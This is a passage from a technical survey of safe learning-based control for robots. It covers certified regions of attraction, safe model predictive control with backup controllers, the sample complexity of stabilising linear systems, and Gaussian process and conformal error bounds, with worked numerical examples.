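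A starting controller removes this time limit, and it doesn't need to perform well. The rule u = −kx gives x' = (1.2 − k)x, so the state shrinks toward zero for every gain k between 0.2 and 2.2. A designer who doesn't know the growth factor can pick k = 1, which works for any factor between 0 and 2. A crude model is therefore often enough, provided the designer knows which direction the input pushes the state. If the system were x' = 1.2x − u instead, k would have to lie between −2.2 and −0.2, so no single gain works for both systems.

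Real inputs also have limits. If u must stay between −1 and 1, the full input at x = 5 just cancels the growth, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. No controller can bring the machine back from further out. A controller's region of attraction is a set of states such that a system starting in the set stays in it and eventually reaches the target. In this example the region can't extend beyond 5, but calculating that limit requires the dynamics, which a learner may not have.

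### Enlarging the region of attraction

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start with a controller that works in a small region and enlarge the region as data come in. They make five assumptions:

- The dynamics are the sum of a known prior model and an unknown error, and both are Lipschitz continuous, as is every policy the method may choose.
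- A statistical model gives a confidence interval for the next state that is valid for all states and inputs at once with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The designer has a Lyapunov function V.
- An initial policy π₀ stabilises the system within some small set around the target.
- The learner observes the full state.

The method repeats four steps. It computes the highest value that V could take at the next state, given the confidence interval. It then looks for a policy and the largest level c such that V is certain to decrease everywhere in the set where V(x) ≤ c. Next, it picks the state and input with the highest model uncertainty among those that provably keep the next state in that set. Finally, it applies this input and adds the result to the data.

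The method checks the decrease on a grid and uses the Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps. Suppose that every state lies within τ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes V(x) by at most L_V τ. It changes V at the next state by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ, because the input changes along with the state. The theorem therefore requires V to decrease at every grid point by more than

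(L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V) τ,

even in the worst case within the confidence interval. If it does, the set is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ.

The balancing example shows how the region grows. Let V(x) = |x| and k = 0.7, with the input limited to 1, and ignore the grid. Suppose that data from |x| ≤ 1 limit the model error to 0.1 in that range, and that the error bound rises by 0.5 for each unit of distance beyond the data. In the outer region the controller applies the maximum input, so 1.2|x| − 1 plus the error bound must be less than |x|. This holds up to |x| = 2. Once the learner has collected data up to 2, it can certify the region up to 2.7, and repeating the process extends the region to 3.2 and then 3.6. The limit is 4.5 rather than 5, because the remaining error of 0.1 uses up part of the decrease in V.

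The same test fails very close to the target. For |x| below 0.2, V shrinks by less than 0.1 per step, which is less than the possible error. Even a perfect model would not fully solve this, because the grid term also requires a minimum decrease. The designer therefore has to establish convergence in the innermost region from what they already know about the starting controller.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that the exploration is thorough. After a finite number of measurements, the learner has certified at least as much as an idealised learner that starts from the same set and is given V at the next state to within a fixed accuracy. Both learners depend on the starting set, so the theorem doesn't help if that set is empty. It also applies only to a theoretical version of the algorithm, because finding the best policy is intractable. The practical version improves the policy by gradient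 descent, then computes its region and returns to the previous policy if the region has shrunk. This version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque. The initial policy was optimal for a prior model with too low a mass and no friction, and it stabilised the pendulum only in a small region. After 50 data points, the method had trained a neural network policy with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and certified a much larger region for it, without ever letting the pendulum fall. This is encouraging because the starting controller came from a model with realistic faults. However, the researchers used a fixed confidence interval width of two standard deviations instead of the theoretical width, so the decrease holds with high probability at each state separately, but no longer at all states simultaneously.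 The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables.

### Keeping a way back to a safe set

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, by Koller and colleagues, keeps the starting region fixed but allows the system to leave it temporarily. The designer supplies a terminal safe set and a backup controller that keeps the state within the constraints forever once it is in that set. The state may leave the set again under the backup controller, as long as it violates no constraint.

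At every step the controller plans T inputs. For each input, it computes a region that contains the resulting state with high probability. All these regions must satisfy the constraints, and the last must lie inside the terminal set. Like other predictive controllers, the controller applies only the first input before planning again. If it finds no new plan, it applies the remaining inputs from the old one and then switches to the backup controller.

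The safety proof is an induction:

1. The state begins in the terminal set. If the first planning problem has no solution, the backup controller takes over and is safe by assumption.
2. If a plan exists, the state stays within the computed regions, so following the plan to its end is safe and leads into the terminal set.
3. After one step, either a new plan exists, which is safe for the same reason, or the rest of the old plan still leads back.

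The result holds for the whole operating time with probability at least 1 − δ. Many other methods guarantee this probability only for each time step, so the risk accumulates over a long run.

Longer plans can bring the system back from further away, but uncertainty grows along the plan. In the balancing example, let the terminal set be |x| ≤ 1 and the model error at most 0.1 per step. With a fixed sequence of inputs, an uncertainty of r becomes 1.2r + 0.1 at the next step. After one to seven steps it is 0.10, 0.22, 0.36, 0.54, 0.74, 0.99 and 1.29. A one-step plan can bring the system back from 1.58, a four-step plan from 2.81 and a six-step plan from 3.33. No seven-step plan exists, because the uncertainty at its end would be larger than the terminal set. If the model error is 0.2, the longest plan has three steps and can bring the system back from only 2.26. The size of the terminal set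 therefore determines how much model error the method can tolerate.

Feedback within the plan reduces this growth, as it does in a tube. With a gain of 0.7, the uncertainty never exceeds 0.2, but the planner must reserve 0.14 of the available input for corrections. Koller and colleagues fix the feedback gains in advance in all their experiments, because optimising them along with the plan seemed too difficult numerically.

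Their pendulum experiment showed the same trade-off. The learner began with 25 samples that the backup controller had collected inside the safe set, and then explored with plans of one to five steps. With one step, it could hardly leave the safe set and soon stopped learning. Four steps worked best. With five, the predictions were so uncertain that exploration became too cautious.

In the second experiment, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole from position −2 to 2.6 on a rail that ended at 3. The researchers ran eight episodes of 50 steps and repeated this six times. They compared their method, which had a two-step return plan, with a predictive controller that had probabilistic constraints but no return plan. Both also planned 5, 10 or 15 steps ahead for performance. The controller without a return plan failed in 87.5% of runs when planning 5 steps ahead, 10.4% at 10 steps and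 18.7% at 15, while the new method failed in none. In successful runs, the new method's average score on the performance objective (lower is better) was about four times the other controller's at 10 steps (661 against 164), but only 7% higher at 15 steps (163 against 153).

Eight episodes and six repetitions make 48 runs per setting. If none of 48 independent runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence, so the experiment supports the theorem but couldn't replace it. A more serious limitation in practice is that the backup controllers in both experiments came from the true dynamics, linearised around the upright position. For the pendulum, the researchers also derived the safe set from the true region of attraction. Neither the true dynamics nor the true region of attraction is available on a real robot, so although the experiments show what a good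 backup controller makes possible, they don't show how to get one.

Koller and colleagues also point out that a filter that replaces an unsafe input with the nearest safe one can keep a system from making progress. Suppose a system can move left, stay, or move right. Moving left leads to the best state, which is forbidden, and moving right leads to the second best. The learned policy proposes left, the filter changes this to staying, and the system never moves. Koller and colleagues avoid this by optimising the performance plan and the return plan together, with the same first input. In the cart-pole task, the learner found no reasonable strategy without the performance plan.

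### How much data a linear system needs

The theory of linear systems shows how much a starting controller helps. Suppose that A and D in the linear system x' = Ax + Du + w are unknown and that no stabilising controller is available. The sample complexity of stabilisation is the number of measurements an algorithm needs to find a stabilising controller with a stated probability.

*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022), by Tsiamis and colleagues, proves that this number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables n. The result applies to underactuated systems, which have fewer inputs than state variables, and it is information-theoretic, so no algorithm can avoid it. To see why, suppose an input acts on the first variable in a chain and each variable passes half its value to the next. An input of size 1 reaches the last variable with size 1/2^(n−1). If the noise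 has standard deviation 1, the learner has to average about 4^(n−1) measurements before the effect is as large as the remaining noise. That is 16 measurements for three variables and about 262,000 for ten.

The same paper proves a more encouraging upper bound. The sample complexity is at most exponential in the controllability index, which is roughly the number of steps the inputs need to influence every state variable. This index can be much smaller than n, so a high-dimensional robot isn't necessarily a hard case. A quadrotor near hover has 12 state variables and four inputs, but its index is only four, because torque changes the rotation rate, which changes the tilt, which changes the horizontal speed, which changes the position.

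Tsiamis and colleagues also study regret, the extra cost of a learner compared with the best controller for the true system. For the linear quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for linear systems with quadratic cost, regret over T steps can scale as exp(n)√T, so the dimension n affects the cost long after the start. They credit Chen and Hazan's *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) with exponential lower bounds on the regret of the initial stabilisation.

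The examples of Tsiamis and colleagues are hard to stabilise because they are hard to identify. The noise leaves some directions of the state undisturbed, so the data contain little information about them. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that stabilisation can be hard even when identification is easy. The paper constructs a class of systems in which the noise excites every mode, yet the number of samples needed to find a stabilising fixed gain still grows exponentially with the dimension. The samples come from a single trajectory with the state fully observed. A fairly accurate model does not help much if only a tiny range of gains stabilises the system.

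A designer who can narrow the system down to a few candidates might look for one controller that stabilises all of them. This too is difficult in general. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (2026) cites a classical result that the existence of such a controller is "rationally undecidable" for three linear systems: no finite sequence of arithmetic operations and comparisons on their coefficients can always settle it. It also cites a 2025 method that learns stabilising policies from a representation of the unstable subspace, the part of the state space in which deviations grow on their own. Focusing on this subspace makes sense because a machine with many state variables may have only one or two unstable directions.

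These worst-case results mean that no general method can be guaranteed to find a starting controller quickly for every system, but they don't show that any particular robot is hard to stabilise. The state may also keep growing while the learner collects samples.

### Methods that begin without a stabilising controller

*Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge*, by Ho and Doyle, needs no starting controller and no bounds known in advance on the system, the disturbance or the noise. The disturbance and noise must still be bounded, and every state variable must be measured and have its own input. This last condition excludes the underactuated systems that cause the exponential lower bound.

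At each step the controller writes the current state as a combination of earlier states, using the coefficients whose absolute values have the smallest sum. It has a record of the input it applied in each of those states and the state that followed. Because the system is linear, the controller can combine these inputs and resulting states with the same coefficients to compute the input that should bring the state to zero.

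In the balancing example, suppose the machine starts at x = 1. The controller has no experience yet and applies no input, so x becomes 1.2. This new state is 1.2 times the earlier one, which led to 1.2 without an input, so without an input the next state would be 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The controller therefore applies −1.44, which brings x to 0. If a disturbance of 0.1 had affected the first step, x would have become 1.3, the controller would have applied −1.3 × 1.3 = −1.69, and the next state would have been 1.2 × 1.3 − 1.69 = −0.13. Errors in past experience carry over in proportion to the coefficients that multiply it, so the method keeps those coefficients small.

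The theorem guarantees that the state remains bounded and eventually settles in a limited region, but the bound on the way there is enormous. Let κ be the size of the disturbances relative to the states observed so far. If κ is above 1, the worst-case bound contains the factor κ^N, with

N = ½ [ μ/(μ − √(κ(1 − μ))) × μ/(1 − μ) ]^n,

where one may choose μ within a certain range below 1 to make N small. For κ = 2, the best choice is about 0.85, and the bracket is about 16. N is then about 8 for one state variable, 127 for two and 2,000 for three. Even with two variables, the factor is 2¹²⁷.

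The controller did far better in simulation than the theorem guarantees. Ho and Doyle ran it on 1,000 random systems with three state variables, and it consistently learned to stabilise them after about ten steps. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to typical behaviour, but it is the only guarantee a user can claim. Boundedness is also weaker than safety, since a pendulum that hits the floor has a bounded state. The method removes the need for a starting controller when the goal is stability, but not when the system must satisfy a hard constraint.

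Policy gradient methods adjust a controller's parameters in the direction that lowers its measured cost. They normally need a stabilising controller to start from, because an unstable system has infinite cost and so no gradient to follow. In 2021, Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz proposed avoiding this requirement by multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. This has the same effect as multiplying the right-hand side of the dynamics by √γ. With γ = 0.6, the balancing machine's growth factor of 1.2 becomes 0.93, so even a controller that does nothing has a finite cost, and policy gradient can improve it. For the cost x² + u², the best gain at this discount is 0.61, which already stabilises the original system because 1.2 − 0.61 = 0.59. In harder cases the method raises γ gradually and starts each round from the previous gain. Their proof covers linear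 systems and, near the target, smooth nonlinear ones.

The discount changes only the calculation, so the machine's real deviation still grows 38-fold in 20 steps during the first trials. The method therefore requires a simulator or a machine that can fall and start again. Lyapunov-guided exploration, which Zhang and Fan proposed in 2023 for systems with many state variables, learns a local model, a controller and a Lyapunov function together and uses the Lyapunov function to decide where to collect data next. That function is only a guess until the learning has finished, so these trials should also take place where a failure does no harm.

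Capone and colleagues (2025) address a different situation, in which a barrier function exists but the model is so uncertain that the safety filter has no valid input. Their method explores during operation, collecting data until the filter has a valid input again. It treats the choice of input as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the result of that option. The method needs no backup controller, but the learner must gain information faster than the state approaches the boundary. If the vehicle approaches the wall at 3 m/s and needs five trial inputs, it travels 15 cm during the trials with 100 measurements a second, and 1.5 m with a camera that delivers ten images a second. Exploration has to begin far enough from the wall to cover this distance as well as the braking distance.

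### When the robot has only images

Every starting controller described so far takes the state as its input, so none can run on an image. Both safe-exploration methods have the same problem when they plan. Koller and colleagues state that their algorithm needs the true state to plan, and suggest starting the plan from a set known to contain that state. In the balancing example, an initial uncertainty of 0.1 has the same effect as one extra step of the plan, which cuts the longest possible plan from six steps to five. A larger perception error quickly uses up the remaining steps.

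Delay is a further problem, even if perception is perfect. If each image shows the state one step earlier, the controller applies −k times the previous state, and the range of stabilising gains shrinks from between 0.2 and 2.2 to between 0.2 and 1. A gain of 1.2, which brings the machine upright in one step when the state is available immediately, now produces growing oscillations. A controller that worked well with motion capture can therefore fail with a camera. A designer should repeat the stability calculation with the camera's delay before using the controller as a backup.

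There are four common substitutes for a starting controller that works from images.

Motion capture can supply the state during training. The existing controller and its safety filter then run as usual while a second controller learns from the onboard images. If the learner makes a mistake, the state-based backup takes over. Motion capture also labels every image with the true state, which provides training data for a perception map. However, all the images show the same room, and the backup stops working when the robot leaves it. The guarantee covers only training, so the image-based controller needs a separate guarantee for deployment.

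A human operator can control the robot without numerical values for the state, and a network can learn to imitate the operator's recorded inputs. The resulting controller takes images from the start, but there is no set in which it is known to be safe. Skilled operators also seldom let the robot get into difficulty, so the recordings contain few examples of the recoveries a backup controller must perform. If the copy of u = −0.7x is wrong by at most 0.1 everywhere, the balancing machine stays within 0.2 of upright, but recordings from small deviations don't bound the error at large ones. Researchers also learn barrier functions from expert demonstrations, which requires separate error bounds. The operator can instead serve as the backup during training, but people react slowly. At 3 m/s, a one-second reaction adds 3 m to the 2.25 m braking distance.

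In simulation, a robot can fall as often as necessary, so the methods from the previous section that need failures can run there, with rendered images if required. The resulting controller then has to cope with a real machine whose dynamics and camera images differ from the simulated ones. Differences in dynamics are easier to handle because a designer can often calculate how much is tolerable. For example, a gain of 0.7, chosen for a growth factor of 1.2, still works for any factor between −0.3 and 1.7. No comparable range exists for differences between rendered and real images. A controller from simulation therefore still needs testing on the real machine, and the first tests need some other backup.

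The fourth substitute is to give the backup controller separate sensors. For the vehicle at the wall, a laser range finder and a wheel encoder measure distance and speed directly, which is enough to decide when to brake. The learned policy can then use the camera, and the filter catches the policy's mistakes. This requires extra hardware and an error bound for the added sensors, which is much easier to establish than one for a neural network that processes images. It protects only against what the sensors detect, and a range finder may miss a glass door or an obstacle above its beam.

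The separate sensor seems the best choice where the hardware permits, because it is the only one of the four options that keeps a state-based backup working after deployment. It helps to choose a backup that needs as few variables as possible. The Segway of Cosner and colleagues used its camera only to measure position, so it could balance without the camera but needed it to determine when to stop. A quadrotor with an inertial sensor can hold itself level without a camera, but it will drift sideways, so this backup keeps it from tumbling but not from hitting a wall.

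Whichever substitute the designer chooses, they should test the starting controller separately before learning begins. The controller doesn't change during the test, so repeated runs from the edge of its claimed safe set all provide evidence about the same controller. These runs should use the final system's sensors, delay and computer. Without this test, a faulty backup in the scheme of Koller and colleagues can go unnoticed for a long time, because it acts only after planning has failed for several steps in a row.

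## Obtaining a bound on the model's error

The filter from the first section relies on b(x, u), the bound on the learned model's error. The bound must be valid, but if it is too large, the filter rejects almost every action the learned policy outputs.

Here z is the pair (x, u) and e(z) is the model's error at z. In the wall example, e(z) is the difference between the true braking rate and the 2 m/s² given in the specification. This difference may vary with the speed and the place on the floor. Four methods can bound the error. All of them assume the state is known, so errors in reading it from an image need a separate bound. In the table, eᵢ is the error measured in a test at the point zᵢ, and E is the largest possible measurement noise.

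| Source of the bound | Limit on the size of e(z) | What the user must know | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disturbance set | W | W | Everywhere |
| Lipschitz constant and data | Size of eᵢ + E + L × distance from z to zᵢ, for the best i | L and E | Everywhere |
| Gaussian process | βσ(z) around the corrected prediction | The kernel, a complexity limit B and a noise level R | Everywhere at once, with probability 1 − δ |
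| Conformal prediction | q, a high quantile of past errors | That new data resemble the calibration data | On average over a distribution, with probability 1 − η |

### A fixed limit and a limit on slope

With a fixed disturbance set, the engineer states a number W that the error never exceeds. If the brakes never lose more than 0.5 m/s², the worst-case deceleration is the 1.5 m/s² of the wet floor in the first section, which gives a stopping distance of 3 m. This needs no data, but W has to cover the worst spot in the whole operating region, so one slippery patch lengthens the assumed braking distance everywhere.

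A Lipschitz constant makes use of tests. If e changes at a rate of at most L, then for every z and every test i

|e(z)| ≤ |eᵢ| + E + L|z − zᵢ|.

Suppose the braking rate changes by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre of floor, and every test shows an error of 0.1 m/s² with noise of up to 0.1 m/s². At 0.6 m from the nearest test, the error bound is 0.5 m/s². Ten tests spaced 1.2 m apart therefore guarantee a braking rate of 1.5 m/s² along a 12 m corridor. If the rate also depends on speed and payload, and each needs ten levels, the engineer has to run 1,000 tests. A quadrotor with 12 state variables and four inputs would need 10¹⁶ tests at ten levels each.

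Both bounds hold with certainty if their constants are correct. No finite L is correct for a floor with a sharp edge between rubber and polished tile.

### Gaussian process bands and the constant B

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel k(z, z'), which specifies how closely the function's values at two points are related. A common choice, the squared exponential kernel, is a bell curve with height 1 at z = z' that falls towards zero with distance. The user picks its width, called the length scale. The bound covers functions built from such bells,

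f(z) = Σ aᵢ k(z, zᵢ),

and the limits of such sums. Together they form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The size of a function in this space is its RKHS norm, whose square is Σ aᵢaⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). The constant B is an assumed upper limit on this norm and has nothing to do with the barrier function B(x).

Slippery patches on the floor illustrate what B means. A patch that is as wide as the kernel's bell and reduces braking by 1 m/s² has norm 1. When patches are far apart, their squared norms add, so n such patches have norm √n. B = 2 thus allows four patches in the whole operating region, and B = 4 allows 16. Abrupt changes between neighbouring points also raise the norm, because they require tall bells of opposite sign side by side. B therefore limits how complicated the error can be, and it also caps the error at any single point. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety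 Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning controllers safely, needs this kind of assumption for zero violations to be feasible.

Write μ(z) and σ(z) for the prediction and the standard deviation of the fitted process. The usual form of the bound comes from *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017):

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z), with β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

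Extreme noise values must be no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The maximum information gain γ is the most that a given number of measurements could reveal about the function, so it grows with their number. The inequality holds for all z at once with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability concerns only the noise, so, as *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out, an adversary could choose the function itself, provided its norm stays within B.

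For the brakes, let R = 0.1 m/s², γ = 10 and δ = 0.01. The square root is then 5.59, and the noise contributes 0.56 to β. Suppose the data have reduced σ from 1 to 0.2 at every speed and place, and the predicted braking rate is still 2 m/s².

- With B = 2, β is 2.56 and the error is at most 0.51 m/s². The worst braking rate is 1.49 m/s², and the vehicle needs 3.0 m to stop from 3 m/s.
- With B = 4, β is 4.56 and the error is at most 0.91 m/s². The worst rate is 1.09 m/s², and the vehicle needs 4.1 m.

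A designer who assumes B = 2 and wants a clearance of 1 m starts braking 4.0 m from the wall. If the correct value is B = 4 and the brakes deliver only 1.09 m/s², the vehicle hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s. By contrast, making δ a hundred times smaller adds only 3 cm to the stopping distance. The quoted failure probability is thus a poor guide to the strength of the guarantee, which depends almost entirely on B.

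The formula above requires λ, the noise variance that the software assumes when it computes σ, to be at least 1. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for smaller λ that replaces R with R/√λ. For R = 0.1 and the matching variance λ = 0.01, this ratio is 1, so the original formula would make the noise term about ten times too small. The new version also replaces γ, which is hard to compute, with a determinant computed directly from the data.

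### What happens when B or the kernel is a guess

Many programs set β by a rule of thumb instead of computing it. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues did this in their pendulum experiment. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of did it too, with values such as β = 2, 3 or 4. SafeOpt tries out controller settings on a running machine and must avoid every setting whose performance falls below a threshold. Its unknown function is the controller's performance instead of the dynamics, but it uses the same band.

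To test the rule of thumb, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the function left the band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the rule worked well for some functions and very badly for others. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function:

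| How the band was set | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with the norm guessed as 2.5 | 1,338 |

The last row is the most worrying. The program used a valid formula with δ = 0.01, so the user would have expected at most 100 failures. The conditions were also favorable, since the kernel was exactly right and the noise was normally distributed.

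A wrong kernel can also invalidate the bound. If a patch is less than about 0.7 times as wide as the bell of a squared exponential kernel, its norm is infinite, so no value of B covers it. A length scale that is too short causes fewer problems. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) shows that the band stays valid for squared exponential kernels if the chosen length scale is no longer than the true one and B is valid for the shorter kernel. B may need to be larger as a result, because a patch with norm 1 has norm 1.2 if the user halves the length scale. For other kernel errors of known size, the same paper derives a wider band, with a larger noise variance, a larger standard deviation and an extra offset that depends on the measured values. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) notes that the standard bands are no longer valid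 when the function lies outside the assumed class.

Models of the dynamics depend on the same constant, B. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses the band in the filter that explores when no input passes. The paper assumes a known B for each state variable and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(n/δ) to cover n variables. It also states that, without some such assumption, it is impossible in general to bound the worst-case error from data.

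A designer can avoid needing B by using a Lipschitz constant for safety and the Gaussian process only to decide what to try next. Fiedler and colleagues do this in a variant of SafeOpt. Its safety proof takes a few lines and involves no probability, and a badly tuned Gaussian process can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers have no established way to derive B from what they know about a machine, whereas a Lipschitz constant can come from physics or a detailed simulation. This seems right for most machines, because an engineer can discuss whether a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 m/s² per metre of floor is reasonable but would struggle to defend a particular RKHS norm.

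### Why finite data cannot certify B or a Lipschitz constant

Suppose someone measures the braking rate at every metre of the corridor and gets exactly 2 m/s² each time. The steepest slope between neighbouring tests is zero. The same data would fit a corridor with a 40 cm wide oil patch between two test points, where the rate falls to 1 m/s², but the steepest slope would then be at least 5 m/s² per metre. More tests would shrink the gaps, but a narrower patch could still fit between them. So even without noise, the steepest observed slope is only a lower limit on L.

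The same holds for B. Among all functions in the RKHS that pass through noise-free data, one has the smallest norm, and software can compute it. The true function has at least this norm and may have a much larger one. Data can therefore prove that an assumed B is too small, but they can never prove that it is large enough. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give an error bound for noise-free data that shows how much this matters:

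|f(z) − s(z)| ≤ P(z)√(B² − S²).

Here s is the function with the smallest norm, S is that norm, and P(z) is a known factor that depends on where the data lie. If S is 1.9, doubling B from 2 to 4 raises the square root from 0.62 to 3.5, which makes the bound more than five times as wide.

Extreme value theory gives a better estimate of L than the steepest observed slope. It describes how the maximum of a large sample is distributed, much as the central limit theorem does for averages. An engineer draws pairs of nearby points at random, computes the slope for each pair, and records the largest slope in each batch of, say, 1,000 pairs. If the slopes have a finite upper limit L and their distribution is regular enough near it, the batch maxima approximately follow a Weibull distribution that ends at L:

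P(largest slope ≤ s) = exp(−((L − s)/a)^c) for s < L.

Fitting a, c and L to the maxima of 50 batches gives an estimate of L and a confidence interval. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020), which derives probabilistic safety guarantees from Lipschitz constants, cites this theory.

The estimate extrapolates from the slopes in the sample, so it works only if these slopes are typical of the steepest ones. Suppose a steep spot takes up one part in 100,000 of the region. The 50,000 pairs then miss it with a probability of about 61%, and the fitted curve would not show the miss. The measurements would also need a safety guarantee before L is known, so Fiedler and colleagues reject estimates of this kind for hard safety requirements.

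Researchers have recently developed two ways to estimate B. Wenzel and colleagues compute the smallest norm S on finer and finer grids and extrapolate to a grid without gaps. They fit the curve c₁ − c₂h^p to S², where h is the largest distance from any point to the nearest grid point, and take √c₁ as the estimate. A second version adds up the changes between successive grids to estimate an upper limit. The curve is based on a theorem that, for certain kernels of limited smoothness and functions slightly smoother than the RKHS requires, the missing part of the norm shrinks at least as fast as a power of h. But the theorem describes the limit of infinitely fine grids, and Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to finite grids is partly heuristic.

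For one-dimensional test functions with known norms, most of Wenzel and colleagues' estimates were within a fraction of a percent of the true value. They describe the second version of their method as always giving an upper limit, but in one of the 16 cases in their table the estimate is 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. A shortfall this small would hardly matter on a robot, but it confirms that the method doesn't guarantee an upper limit. In a control example, they estimated the norm of a predictive controller for a chemical reactor, fitted an approximation to 50 random points, and found no violation of the resulting error bound on a grid of 100 × 100 points. The method needs noise-free values on a dense grid. Their grids for two variables had up to 81² = 6,561 points, and the same spacing for a quadrotor's 16 states and inputs would require more than 10³⁰ points.

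In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) allow noisy data and, as *PACSBO* (2024) did, estimate the norm while the controller is being tuned. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise and computes their norms. It discards a calculated number of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as B. With 99% confidence, this B is large enough with a probability of at least 90%. With δ = 0.01 for the band, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, compared with 99% if B were known to be large enough.

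The estimate was too small for two of 200 test functions. Another test compared the estimate with guesses of the norm for a function whose norm was 5. A guess of 25 made SafeOpt so cautious that it didn't find the best setting in the available time, and a guess of 1 led to unsafe trials. With the estimate, the search stayed safe and found the best setting. The algorithm also improved the controller of a real rotating pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

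The guarantee assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a prior belief about the function. If none of the random functions includes a narrow oil patch, the estimate won't allow for one either. Instead of guessing a number, the user now guesses what typical functions look like, which is easier, but data can't guarantee that the guess is right.

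### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids these constants. It takes n test points not used to fit the model and sorts their errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure probability η, the bound q is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − η), rounded up. The next error is at most q with probability at least 1 − η. With 99 braking tests and η = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 0.3 m/s², the brakes deliver at least 1.7 m/s² with 90% probability, and the vehicle stops within 2.65 m.

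The proof is a counting argument that assumes the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and in 90 of them it is at most q. The proof holds however complicated the model is.

The guarantee is an average over that distribution. If 8% of stops happen on a wet floor, q may be too small for every wet stop and still hold 92% of the time. The guarantee also covers only one prediction. A simple way to cover a whole run is to divide the permitted failure probability among its steps. For a one-minute run at ten steps a second with a total failure probability of 1%, the permitted probability per step is 1/60,000, and a finite q exists only with at least 59,999 calibration points.

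Changing the controller breaks exchangeability. Suppose a cautious driver collected the calibration data at 1 m/s and the learned controller then drives at 3 m/s, where the brakes behave differently. The old errors are weak evidence about the new ones, however many were collected. This problem is inherent in learning-based control because the bound shapes the controller, and the controller then takes the machine to states other than those the bound was computed for. An optimising planner makes the problem worse because it tends to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong. Collecting new calibration data with the new controller restores exchangeability, but the machine has to run under that controller before there is a bound for it. Consecutive steps of a single run aren't exchangeable either, since each state depends on the one before.

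### Conformal bounds outside the training data

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) extends conformal prediction to states that the calibration data represent poorly. Earlier planners of this type kept the robot in a "trusted domain" near its training data. The new method lets the robot leave this domain temporarily, with a wider safety margin.

It gives each calibration point a weight of ρ^d, where d is the distance to the planned state and input and ρ is a number below 1. The planned point itself gets weight 1 and an infinite error, since nobody has measured it. After rescaling the weights to add up to 1, the method takes q as the weighted quantile. The guaranteed probability is no longer 1 − η but

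1 − η − Σ wᵢDᵢ.

Dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes if calibration error i and the new error swap places. It is zero under exchangeability and otherwise unknown. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the distribution of the error changes gradually, by at most c per unit of distance. The guaranteed probability then falls by at most 2c times the weighted average distance. The user has to supply c, which is a Lipschitz constant for distributions. If c is 0.1 and the average distance is 0.2, the guaranteed probability falls by 4 percentage points per step. Over a plan of 15 steps, that reduces a nominal probability of 90% to 30%, before a further deduction for the width of the tube.

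A second neural network predicts the typical shape of the error at each point, and the conformal step scales this shape to an ellipsoid of the right size. The planner uses system level synthesis, which optimises the planned path and the feedback corrections together by choosing how each disturbance affects later states. The planner builds a tube from the ellipsoids and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles. The objective also penalises moving away from the calibration data.

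Replanning weakens the guarantee further. In the experiments, each step had a permitted failure probability of 0.1/15, and these probabilities add up over successive plans under the theorem. After 150 control steps, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure is zero, even if the error distribution does not drift. The controller for the simulated car took about 127 ms per step, so 150 steps take about 19 seconds. The program also leaves out the error from linearising the model, which Srinivasan and colleagues found to be small. It also adds new data during the run, which may violate the independence that the proof assumes.

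The simulations went better than these figures would lead one to expect. In one, a car had to cross a region where there was no training data and where the steering and acceleration differed from the model. An ordinary predictive controller failed in two of ten runs, a version with the same error radius in all directions failed in one, and the full method failed in none. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. With a simulated quadcopter, the full method succeeded in eight of ten runs and the ordinary controller in four. One of the full method's two failures was a numerical problem without a collision.

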